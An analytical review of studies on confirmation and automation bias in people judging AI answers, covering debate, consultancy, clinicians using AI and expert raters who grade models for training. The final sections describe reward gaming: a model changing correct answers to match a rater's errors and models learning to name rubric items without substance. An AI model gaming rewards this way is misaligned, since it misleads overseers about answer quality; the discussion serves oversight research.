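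Participants began with almost no idea which answers were right, giving the correct one an average probability only slightly above 50%. By the end, 74% of their answers were correct, compared with 73% in the group with research questions. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.19). GPT-4 had answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, so anyone who copied all its answers would have scored 75%.

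Participants gained a point when they overruled a wrong answer and lost one when they overruled a right answer. Because they scored about the same as GPT-4, they must have done each about equally often. GPT-4 gave three times as many right answers as wrong ones, so participants were about three times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. They could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but not well enough to improve on GPT-4's score.

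Research made participants surer of GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though from start to finish they moved less towards its wrong answers than its right ones. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that someone who began at 50%, without the research questions, would end up about 88% sure of a right answer and 78% sure of a wrong one.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Many participants took their failure to find evidence against GPT-4's answer as support for it. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

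Finding no contrary evidence can justify slightly more confidence in an answer. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research turns up contrary evidence for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. A person should then be 80% sure of the answer after finding nothing and 33% sure after finding contrary evidence. Averaged over wrong answers, confidence should fall from 75% to about 66%. The freelancers' confidence in wrong answers rose instead, so they probably gave too much weight to finding nothing or to details that fitted the answer.

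The rise may have other causes. Websites may contain the same mistakes that GPT-4 learned from them, in which case even a careful reader would become more confident in some wrong answers. The study also had only twelve wrong answers and no group that waited 20 minutes without doing research.

GPT-4's research questions did not solve the problem. Specialists who reviewed the twelve wrong answers thought only 39% of the accompanying questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth, rising to 55% for those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. In the first wave of the study, participants who received the questions did slightly worse than the others (72% against 74%, p = 0.027), and in the second wave there was no clear difference. One participant who worked through the questions concluded that the "AI answer aligned with my research", but this agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed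 because GPT-4's questions had determined what that research covered.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

An influential earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) had more encouraging results. People who talked to a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either people or the model did alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific information, strategies that Bowman and colleagues thought had helped.

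Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found little sign of this on MMLU, a set of exam-style factual questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended with a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended with a wrong one (p = 0.013). They did best when they sent none. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

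They suggest that participants may have simply answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. With this rule, a person and a model can do better together than either alone, even if the person cannot judge the model's arguments at all.

Suppose that an evaluator thinks she knows the answers to 40 questions out of 100 and is right about 36 of them. She accepts the model's answer to the other 60. If the model is right 70% of the time on both sets, she ends up with 36 + 42 = 78 correct answers, compared with the model's 70. If a newer model is right 95% of the time, she gets 36 + 57 = 93, and the model alone would get 95. In general:

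gain over the model alone = *k*(*h* − *m*)

Here *k* is the share of questions she thinks she can answer, *h* is how often she is right about them, and *m* is how often the model is right about them. The gain disappears when *m* reaches *h* and becomes a loss when *m* exceeds *h*. She accepts all of the model's answers to the other 60 questions, so she never catches a mistake there. The rule therefore stops being useful once *m* reaches *h*, which is when scalable oversight is supposed to help.

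Domain expertise increases both *k* and *h*, so under this rule an expert adds more than a novice and does so for longer. Someone who feels expert but isn't has a large *k* without matching accuracy, and will start making the results worse sooner.

The message counts are only indirect evidence that people followed this rule. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, and a long conversation might still have helped with them. But the results of a second task in the same experiment fit the explanation. Participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time, so hardly anyone could have known the answers beforehand. Conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy there.

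### What the freelancers' experience can tell us

Recchia and colleagues also asked the freelancers whether they had medical or legal experience, experience with invented languages, or native-level English. None of these made a significant difference to how likely they were to answer correctly (p ≥ 0.26).

This is a weak test of expertise. Participants answered yes or no, so a clinic receptionist and a retired surgeon might both have claimed medical experience. The analysis also looked for one effect of medical experience across all four subjects. If experience helped only with surgery, including the questions about contracts and Lojban would have made the benefit harder to detect. Finally, the test covered estimates made both before and after participants saw GPT-4's answer, so it could have shown that experienced people knew more, but not that they were better or worse at noticing when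 GPT-4 was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues warn that the strong bias they observed might not appear in expert judges, who would find the answers easier to check. An expert is more likely to know where to look for contrary evidence, and so more likely to learn something when they don't find it. But Recchia and colleagues also worry that even highly trained evaluators will assume a model is competent because it has done well elsewhere. Their study cannot show which of these effects matters more.

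### Physicians who could watch the results

The freelancers had to find the evidence against the AI themselves, whereas Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, showed physicians such evidence one patient at a time. The physicians imagined they were treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of their 60 fictitious patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

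The patients' group labels made no difference to recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues counted the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

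| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Drug worked: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Drug worked: average rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Drug useless: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Drug useless: average rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, physicians treated the "highly sensitive" patients more often and thought the drug worked better for them. When the drug did work, believing the labels harmed the other group. Physicians left about 13 of those 30 patients untreated, and treating them would have produced six or seven more recoveries.

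Following the labels also left physicians with less evidence for checking them. In the second experiment, they treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left only about seven to show what happened without the drug. This can't be the whole explanation, because they treated about 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left about 19 untreated, which allowed a reasonable comparison. The recovery rate was the same with and without the drug, yet they gave it an average rating of 47.

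In both experiments, 70% of treated patients recovered, and the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70. Physicians may have rated the drug by how often treated patients got better, without considering how many would have recovered anyway. That mistake could explain why they overrated a useless drug, but not why they rated it about 20 points higher for one group than the other.

In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked the physicians how reliable the AI seemed and what they thought of AI in general. Neither opinion made a significant difference to how often they gave the drug or how much the labels influenced that choice. As with the Greek teachers, the physicians' opinions of AI were a poor guide to what they did.

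Laypeople had made the same mistakes in *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (Vinas and colleagues, 2025), which gave anonymous internet users a similar task. This suggests that a medical qualification does not remove the problem. But only the physicians read that the labels came from an AI, and the earlier study also examined what happens when treatment is scarce. Because no group of laypeople did the physicians' version, we can't tell whether the physicians were misled more or less than laypeople would have been.

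The task also gave the physicians little chance to use what they knew, because Vinas and colleagues invented the disease and the drug so that medical knowledge could not affect the results. The experiments therefore tested how well physicians learn from a series of outcomes, a skill that most medical work doesn't train very directly. The physicians had practised for 13 years on average in the first experiment and 11 in the second, but Vinas and colleagues did not compare those with long careers to those with short ones. They suggest that physicians with research training might be more inclined to test the labels.

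They also consider a more charitable explanation. Physicians normally work with validated classifications, and they weren't told in the instructions that this one was experimental, so giving the drug according to the labels may have been sensible at first. That is a weaker excuse for the final ratings, because by then the physicians had seen 60 results that didn't support the labels.

### Showing the evaluator both sides

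If seeing one answer gives evaluators a belief to defend, showing them arguments for each answer might help. Recchia and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment in which 192 people talked to a language model before answering difficult two-choice questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only talked to it were right 69% of the time, and those who first read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, reports that the arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

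*Debate* extends the same idea by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a judge decides between them. Its supporters hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on claims about COVID-19. From 650 candidates, they chose 34 judges with mainstream scientific views and 34 who were sceptics, believing that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The judges assessed specific claims, such as whether cloth masks block less than surgical ones, before and after three rounds of argument. They could question the AI systems but could not look up the sources.

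| Judges' accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Mainstream, single adviser | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical, single adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both groups by about seven percentage points. The 15-point benefit that Rahman and colleagues emphasise for mainstream judges is the gap between the judges' final accuracy with debate and with a single adviser. About half of that gap exists because the single adviser made them less accurate. For sceptics, the corresponding gap was about five points and could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

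The single-adviser sessions can also be sorted by whether the adviser agreed with the judge's first answer. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| With a single adviser | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a wrong answer that the adviser supported | 39 of 43 (91%) | 34 of 47 (72%) |
| Rejected correct advice that contradicted them | 9 of 40 (23%) | 12 of 43 (28%) |
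| Gave up a correct answer for wrong advice | 46 of 76 (61%) | 25 of 64 (39%) |
| Gave up a correct answer that the adviser supported | 6 of 68 (9%) | 8 of 67 (12%) |

Mainstream judges made more false confirmation errors than sceptics, but they also gave up more correct answers when the adviser was wrong. The simplest explanation is that mainstream judges were more willing to follow an AI whatever it argued, which is closer to automation bias than to confirmation bias. Each judge took part in several sessions, so these differences are less certain than the counts suggest. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often made judges resist, but they switched to the adviser's answer in 133 of 223 disagreements (60%).

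Overall, mainstream judges corrected about as many of their wrong first answers after a debate (36 of 83) as after hearing a single adviser (35 of 83). But they gave up fewer of their correct answers, 13% after a debate compared with 36% after hearing one adviser. They also corrected far more mistakes after hearing both sides (43%) than when a single adviser agreed with the wrong answer (9%).

Some of debate's advantage may come from the choice of judges. Rahman and colleagues ran the debates second, with 51 people they had picked from the first phase partly for their thoughtful engagement. These judges had more practice and were probably more careful. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, so those results don't show how people with different beliefs would respond.

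### Judges with a mistaken starting point

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of repeated judges by giving each person only one session. The 507 participants were non-experts, and the study covered ten scientific or technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror molecules. Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example about whether humans have built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then judged a more specific claim that tended to go with the general one, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s.

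In the main debate condition, accuracy on the specific claims rose from 41% to 58% (p = 0.028). With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. The debate group started lower, and the two conditions' final scores alone do not differ significantly (p about 0.25 by a rough calculation). But after debate, 19 people moved to the correct answer and only four moved away from it. If people had changed answers at random, the split would have been about 13 to 10.

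Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it with other people or with AI systems. Including the answers they gave before the discussion brings the number of debate judges to 324. The percentages below are calculated from the published results for all three groups.

| Judges' general belief | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| True (181 people) | 65% | 70% |
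| False (143 people) | 28% | 44% |

Debate helped people with a false general belief more, though they also had more mistakes to correct. Even after debate, their accuracy was below the 50% expected from random guessing. Hearing a good case for the truth corrected some of the mistakes that followed from their belief, but most remained.

Neither debate study tested experts. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar topics, partly because familiarity can affect confirmation bias, and Rahman and colleagues selected judges for their opinions. Holding the mainstream view is also a poor proxy for knowledge, since mainstream judges began only two to four points more accurate than sceptics. An expert would begin with more correct answers, so a persuasive adviser who is wrong could talk her out of more of them. She might also be harder to persuade, in which case debate would protect fewer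 of her correct answers than it did for these judges. Debate would then help her mainly by correcting her mistakes, especially those that an AI adviser would have confirmed.

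## Why the studies disagree

When researchers study how clinicians use AI, expertise is the factor they test most often, and their results conflict. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each, and 34 of these looked at expertise. Nine found that AI help improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally, six that it helped non-experts more, and two that it helped experts more. (The review's discussion gives these as shares of 16 studies, although they add up to 17.)

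Ten studies measured how expertise affected clinicians' behaviour, mostly how often they agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. In five, experts went along with the AI less often than non-experts, and the other five showed no clear relation. The preprint, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025), had reported eleven, four in which experts agreed less and seven with no clear relation. Both versions cover 45 studies from the same search, so the counts probably changed because the reviewers classified mixed results differently.

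Five of the ten studies found that experts agreed with the AI less than non-experts did, and the other five found no clear difference. None found that experts agreed more. If expertise made no difference, chance should produce about as many findings in one direction as in the other. Experts therefore probably do tend to agree with AI less, and some of the studies were too small to detect it.

Agreement is a poor measure of deference because people who ignore the AI still agree with it sometimes. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and a novice 60%, on yes-or-no questions, and neither listens to the AI. When the AI is right, the expert agrees with it 90% of the time and the novice 60%. When it is wrong, the expert agrees 10% of the time and the novice 40%. The expert looks more trusting in the first case and more independent in the second only because the expert answers more questions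 correctly.

The review also leaves out much of the evidence on advice that confirms what an evaluator already believes. Its minimum of 30 participants would exclude the studies of aneurysms (9 participants), Barrett's oesophagus (22) and lung cancer (20). And it does not report what clinicians did when they and the AI had made the same mistake.

### The cases side by side

The table lists the main cases from the earlier sections, and its last three columns cover the three questions about expertise. A dash means there is no usable figure or comparison.

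| Study | Who counted as expert | First judgement recorded? | Less expert group? | AI right / experts right alone | Catch more wrong contradicting advice? | Reject more correct contradicting advice? | Accept more wrong congenial advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues, chest X-rays | Radiologists | No | Yes | 75% / – | Less wrong advice accepted in total | – | – |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | Very experienced radiologists | No | Yes | 76% / – | Less wrong advice accepted in total | – | – |
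| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, breast scans | Advanced residents | No | Yes | 50% / – | Less wrong advice accepted in total | – | – |
| Kim and colleagues, aneurysms | Most experienced radiologists | Yes | Yes | False alarms on 10 of 20 scans / – | Yes | – | Unclear |
| *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media*, ear infections | Experienced physicians | Yes | Yes | 86% / – | Yes | No, they rejected less | – |
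| Wies and colleagues, melanoma | Clinicians who matched the AI's accuracy | Yes | Yes | 80% / 87% | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Roser and colleagues, Barrett's oesophagus | Endoscopists with more Barrett's experience | Yes | Yes | 85% / 71% | No clear difference | Perhaps | No clear difference |
| Prelaj and colleagues, lung cancer | Lung cancer specialists | Yes | Yes | – | No clear difference | – | – |
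| Rosbach and colleagues, tumour cells | Nearly all participants | Yes | No | Accurate on about half the images / – | – | – | – |
| Rosenbacke, ear infections | All participants | Yes | No | 60% / 50% | – | – | – |
| Wysocki and colleagues, COVID-19 | All participants | No | No | Wrong for 2 of 10 patients / – | – | – | – |
| Bashkirova and Krpan, mental health | People who claimed more expertise | Yes | Yes | No accuracy measured | More sceptical of contradicting advice | More sceptical of contradicting advice | – |
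| Selten and colleagues, policing | All participants | No | No | No correct answer | – | – | – |
| Goulas and colleagues, marking | All participants | No | No | Always wrong / – | – | – | – |

The studies disagree mostly about what experts do when an AI contradicts them. Only the melanoma and Barrett's studies give usable rates, for both a stronger and a weaker group, of how often evaluators kept mistakes that the AI also made. In both studies, each group kept about 90% or more of these mistakes. Five differences in how researchers ran and scored the studies explain much of the remaining disagreement.

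### Five sources of disagreement

Studies differ in whether they report counts or rates. In the melanoma data, the weakest clinicians rejected correct contradicting advice in 19 of every 100 judgements, and the best clinicians did so in 3. But correct advice contradicted the weakest clinicians more often, and the two groups rejected similar shares of it (50% and 46%).

Percentage gains can also mislead. In a second task in the lung cancer study, physicians estimated which of five ranges a patient's survival would fall into. Prelaj and colleagues report that the AI raised the probability of a correct estimate by 61% for non-experts and 14% for specialists. But this contrast is based on a net gain of twelve correct answers among all the physicians, from 33 of 200 assessments without the AI to 45 with it.

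Studies also differ in whether they test people's expertise or ask about it. The psychologists who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of contradicting advice, but the melanoma clinicians with the highest tested accuracy followed it about as often as the least accurate. Confidence may explain the difference. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which less confident clinicians were more likely to switch to the AI's answer, and one in which more confident clinicians were less likely to follow wrong advice. A self-rating probably reflects confidence as well as knowledge, and years of practice may too, as with the experts in the Barrett's study.

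Whether the AI is better or worse than the experts matters even when everyone responds to it in the same way. Suppose that people switch to the AI's answer in a fixed share *s* of disagreements, no matter who is right, and never change an answer that the AI agrees with. If the AI is right with probability *a* and the person with probability *h*, then:

change in accuracy = *s*(*a* − *h*)

A researcher who measures only performance could conclude that AI advice harms experts or that it helps them, depending on which AI was in the study. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time and a novice who is right 60% of the time each switch to the AI's answer in half of their disagreements with it, regardless of who is right. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the expert's accuracy falls by 5 percentage points and the novice's rises by 10. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the expert gains 2.5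 points and the novice gains 17.5. These results hold even if the person and the AI tend to make the same errors, because the share of cases where only the AI is right minus the share where only the person is right always equals the difference in their accuracy.

Jackson and colleagues similarly explain the mixed results on performance by arguing that expertise mainly predicts how readily clinicians accept advice, and that whether this helps depends on how accurate the clinicians are compared with the AI. They consider experts' lower trust broadly appropriate, because experts usually have the least to gain. They also cite Tschandl and colleagues, who studied skin cancer diagnosis and advised experts to ignore the AI or not use it when they are confident in their first diagnosis.

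That advice can fail when the AI is better than the expert. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,384 cases in which a dermatologist was wrong and the AI right, and 569 in which the dermatologist was right and the AI wrong. The AI was right in 71% of these disagreements, but the dermatologists switched in only 11% of them. They switched to the right answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) and to the wrong one in 82 of the 569 (14%), so they showed no sign of knowing when to switch. The paper also reports that dermatologists followed correct advice more often than wrong advice overall, but that probably reflects the many cases in which dermatologist and AI were both right from the start.

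The dermatologists kept their correct answers more often but accepted correct advice less often than members of the public who had classified paintings in an earlier study. Küper and colleagues suggest that expertise, the higher stakes of medical decisions and lower trust in the AI may all have contributed. The two groups did different tasks, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to expertise.

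Researchers also use "confirmation" to mean two different things. The psychologists saw advice that agreed or disagreed with their own diagnosis. For the Greek teachers, the AI's harsh mark could at most have matched their beliefs about machines. Knowing a subject well may help someone notice a wrong answer, but there is little reason to expect it to correct a mistaken belief about machines. Evidence that teachers defer to an AI therefore need not conflict with evidence that psychologists resist one.

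Some findings fit either meaning. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people agreed more with an AI that made human-like mistakes than with an equally accurate AI that made unusual ones. The first AI may have given the answers people already had in mind, or it may have seemed more like a sensible colleague. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to record people's answers before they see the AI's and ask what they think of the AI.

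The last difference is sample size, which matters because the most informative cases are rare. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, twelve dermatologists classified about 100 images each. They were right and the AI wrong in only about 10% of cases. They switched to the wrong answer in 39% of those, but the confidence interval runs from 23% to 56%, so their resistance to bad advice could be good or poor.

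Shared mistakes are scarce as well. The Barrett's study had 24 among experts and 60 among non-experts. If experts really corrected 20% of such mistakes and non-experts 7%, a study of that size would detect the difference only about one time in three. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it counts every mistake as independent evidence and mistakes tend to cluster. More than half of the examiners misjudged the same ten of the 96 videos.

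Small samples also make the results sensitive to how researchers group participants. The radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* could not examine whether experienced readers switched less, because its experience bands were too broad. Victor Rosenbacke's thesis, which probably used the melanoma data, divided clinicians into quarters by performance and reported that the best performers benefited more from correct contradicting advice. Wies and colleagues' grouping of the melanoma clinicians showed hardly any difference.

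### An experiment that could settle the matter

A decisive experiment would use a task with two possible answers and a verified correct one, such as judging whether a mole is a melanoma. Researchers would first test participants' accuracy on a separate set of cases and use the scores to divide them into experts and novices. Using separate cases avoids the selection by luck that affected the melanoma groups. Each participant would then judge new cases alone, and judge the same cases again two weeks later with advice.

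The advice has to be sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and it has to sometimes agree with the participant's first judgement and sometimes contradict it. When there are only two possible answers, researchers can't set accuracy and agreement independently for a given case, because advice that agrees with a wrong judgement must also be wrong. But they can decide at random whether the advice will be right, whatever the participant answered, with a 75% chance of being right, for example. The AI's errors will then be independent of the participant's, and the researchers can truthfully tell everyone how accurate it is.

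For a participant who is right 70% of the time alone, 100 cases would produce on average:

- 52.5 with correct advice that agrees
- 22.5 with correct advice that contradicts
- 17.5 with wrong advice that contradicts
- 7.5 with wrong advice that agrees

Matching the difficulty of the cases is harder. If experts and novices read the same images, the experts' mistakes will mostly be on the hardest ones, where a second look is least likely to help. Expertise would then seem to protect less than it does. Researchers could instead give each group cases that its members get right about 70% of the time. They could also include some images that both groups often misjudge, to check whether the result holds when both make the same mistake.

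Some further cases should come back without any advice, to show how often people revise an answer unprompted.

The main test is whether the effect of agreement differs between experts and novices, which statisticians call an interaction. For wrong advice, it is:

*D* = (*E*<sub>agree</sub> − *E*<sub>contradict</sub>) − (*N*<sub>agree</sub> − *N*<sub>contradict</sub>)

*E*<sub>agree</sub> is the share of wrong advice that experts accept when it agrees with their first judgement, and *E*<sub>contradict</sub> is the share they accept when it contradicts that judgement. The *N* terms are the same shares for novices. If *D* is negative, expertise weakens the tendency to accept wrong advice that agrees with a first judgement, and if *D* is positive, expertise strengthens it.

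Researchers should also report the four shares, because *D* can be positive even when experts accept less wrong advice of both kinds. If novices accept 90% of wrong advice that agrees with them and 45% of wrong advice that contradicts them, while experts accept 80% and 25%, *D* is +10 percentage points. The same calculation for correct advice would show whether experts reject more corrections as well as more wrong advice.

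### How many judgements it needs

Suppose instead that experts accept 80% of wrong advice that agrees with them and 45% of wrong advice that contradicts them, while novices accept 90% and 45%. *D* is then −10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgements needed in each of the four cells is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.10² ≈ 584

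The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that significance level and chance of detection. The second bracket adds up the random variation in the four shares, and the last term is the square of the difference to be detected. Comparing only the 80% with the 90% would take about 200 judgements per group. Detecting a *D* of 5 points instead of 10 would take nearly four times as many judgements per cell, about 2,200.

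*The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* shows how much harder interactions are to detect than simple effects. It compared a neutral AI with one presented as socially intelligent. The second AI persuaded people to give up more of their correct answers (32.3% against 24.2%) and to correct more of their mistakes (39.4% against 26.3%). With 2,772 judgements, both effects were clear, but it was uncertain whether one was larger than the other (p = .289). By the formula above, the study would have needed about 2,600 judgements per cell to detect a 5-point difference between the two effects, and it had about 700.

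The figure of 584 also holds only if every judgement is independent, but some people change their minds more readily than others. If each participant contributes 7.5 shared mistakes, and we assume a correlation of 0.1 between one person's responses, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + 6.5 × 0.1 = 1.65, to about 960 per cell. A study would then need roughly 130 experts and 130 novices, each judging 100 cases with advice, plus the cases without it. The stronger groups in the melanoma and Barrett's studies supplied only 37 shared mistakes combined.

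Recruiting that many specialists is possible, since Agarwal and colleagues studied 227 radiologists. Making the AI wrong half the time would double the shared mistakes per person, so the study would need fewer specialists. But the AI's agreement would then be no evidence that a participant was correct, and participants who knew the AI's accuracy would be right to ignore that agreement.

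## What this means for using expert raters

AI companies pay many specialists to judge their models' answers, and use those judgements to compare models and decide what the next one should learn. Specialists often have a view of the question before they read the answer. If they accept answers that match their view and reject the rest, the company measures agreement with its raters, which differs from accuracy whenever the raters are wrong.

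### From a physician's opinion to a training reward

Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford University, now grades chatbots' medical answers for Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI laboratories (Gold, 2026, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*). Mercor's experts consult others in their field, write a rubric listing what a good answer should include or avoid, and grade answers against it. The grades are used in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers like the ones that scored well.

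Chiao told Gold that she steps in when she sees "things that don't quite make sense". That is a sensible reaction to a strange answer, but an answer that repeated one of her own mistakes would make sense to her.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians have reviewed over 700,000 model responses, and that the company turns their feedback into rubrics and other criteria for evaluating its models.

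*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) scores answers to each question using a rubric of 7 to 20 items, weighted by importance. A language model checks the answer against the rubric, and the reward is either the weighted share of items the answer satisfies or one overall score the model gives based on the whole list. Language models also wrote these rubrics, working from reference answers, whereas physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations.

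A rubric can reflect its author's mistaken beliefs. Suppose a physician's rubric gives 5 points for recommending the drug she considers best, 3 for explaining when to seek urgent care and 2 for asking about allergies. If recent trials have shown that another drug works better, an answer recommending that drug can earn at most 5 of the 10 points, while one recommending her preferred drug can earn all 10. Because the rubric records her first judgement, this bias is present before she reads either answer.

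### How often experts agree

Developers often check expert ratings by comparing raters with each other. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians judged whether answers met 911 rubric items. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians, 135 in all, on 82,500 such decisions.

Other researchers have measured agreement outside clinical rubrics. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professionals from 44 occupations compare AI models' work with human experts' work, without telling them which was which. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had two experts rate AI emotional support on three qualities. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) had experts answer the same questions about 24 papers on microbes and cancer.

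| | What the experts judged | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|
| *JHealthBench-L* | Whether medical answers met rubric items | Balanced F1 0.76, kappa 0.51 |
| *ClinConsensus* | Whether medical answers met rubric items | Balanced F1 0.77 on average |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which piece of professional work was better | 71% |
| *What Users Cannot See* | Three qualities of emotional support | Kappa 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 |
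| *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* | Multiple-choice questions about research papers | Krippendorff's alpha 0.34 |

Balanced F1 averages two raters' agreement on the items they consider met and their agreement on the items they consider unmet. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.5 for coin-flipping when half the items are met. Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

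Specialists often disagree, even about whether an answer meets a written criterion. An automated grader agrees with them nearly as often as they agree with each other. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), GPT-4.1 applied 41,180 HealthBench-style criteria to the AI Overviews in Google's search results. On HealthBench's own data, GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians, measured by balanced F1, was 0.71. *Health-SCORE* (2026) cites HealthBench's finding that the same grader matched or exceeded average physician agreement in five of seven themes. In GDPval, an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. A program can therefore imitate specialists' grading reasonably well, presumably including some of their mistakes.

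We can't infer much about experts' accuracy from how often they agree unless we know how much their errors overlap. If every GDPval comparison had a correct answer and the two experts were equally accurate with independent errors, 71% agreement would mean that each was right about 82% of the time. If they shared errors, they could have agreed just as often while being less accurate. Many of the comparisons also involved matters of taste, such as layout and style, so some may have had no correct answer.

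Better models may be harder to judge consistently. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a human's. When other experts re-rated tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a human, 23% of the ratings favored GPT-5. The results in *ClinConsensus* are more mixed. The two groups agreed poorly on 29% of Claude Opus 4.6's cases, but on only 5% to 7% of cases from the three models with the highest agreement, including GPT-5.2.

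### A thousand answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 950 right, and an expert answering alone would get 900 right. She accepts the model's answer if it matches her own and otherwise rejects it. The first column of figures assumes that her errors are independent of the model's. The second assumes that there are 40 questions they both get wrong.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
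|---|---|---|
| Both right | 855 | 890 |
| Only the model right | 95 | 60 |
| Only the expert right | 45 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 40 |
| **Answers she accepts** | **860** | **930** |
| Wrong answers among them | 5 | 40 |
| **Answers she rejects** | **140** | **70** |
| Correct answers among them | 95 | 60 |

If the expert's errors are independent of the model's, she catches 45 of the model's 50 mistakes, and only 5 of the 860 answers she accepts are wrong. But about two thirds of the answers she rejects are correct.

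With shared errors, she catches only 10 of the 50 mistakes and approves the other 40. Her rejections are also less reliable, since 60 of the 70 answers she rejects are correct. Under the eight-outcome classification, the 40 wrong approvals are false confirmation errors and the 60 wrong rejections are true conflict errors.

A developer could easily miss the difference. In both cases, the rater gets 900 of her 1,000 labels right, because she labels each answer correctly whenever her own answer is correct. Checking a random sample of her labels against verified answers would therefore show about 90% accuracy in both cases. To detect the difference, the developer would have to count the rater's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, and know how many mistakes the model had made.

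She scores the model at 86% in the first case and 93% in the second. The second score is closer to the true 95%, but only because she counts 40 wrong answers as right. If a rival model were 90% accurate and made exactly the mistakes she makes, she would give it 100% and rank it first.

### What a model learns from these labels

Suppose the developer now rewards the model for every answer the expert accepts. In the shared-error case, the model can raise its score from 93% to 100% by changing the 70 answers she rejected. That would correct 10 mistakes but make 60 correct answers wrong, so its true accuracy would fall from 95% to 90% while the developer saw only the score improve. The 40 mistakes the model shares with the expert would remain, because each one earns a reward.

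A real model would probably not copy all of the expert's mistakes, because it can learn only those that follow a pattern. If she misreads one question in ten at random, her wrong labels have no consistent direction, and a model trained on thousands of her labels may learn the correct rule behind the majority and become more accurate than she is. But if she relies on an outdated guideline, she applies it the same way each time, and the model can learn it as easily as a correct one. Mistakes that the model already shares with her are more likely to be systematic like this, because both may have learned them from the same textbooks.

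*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives evidence that models learn what a rubric rewards even when it makes their answers worse. In medicine, naming a checklist item without analysing it raised the reward 32% as much as adding substance the user hadn't asked for. After training on rubric rewards, the appropriateness of answers fell by 28.9 points in medicine and 11.2 in science, but rose by 16.0 in writing, where naming items didn't detectably raise the reward. A redesigned reward cut the figure for naming items in medicine from 32% to 6%.

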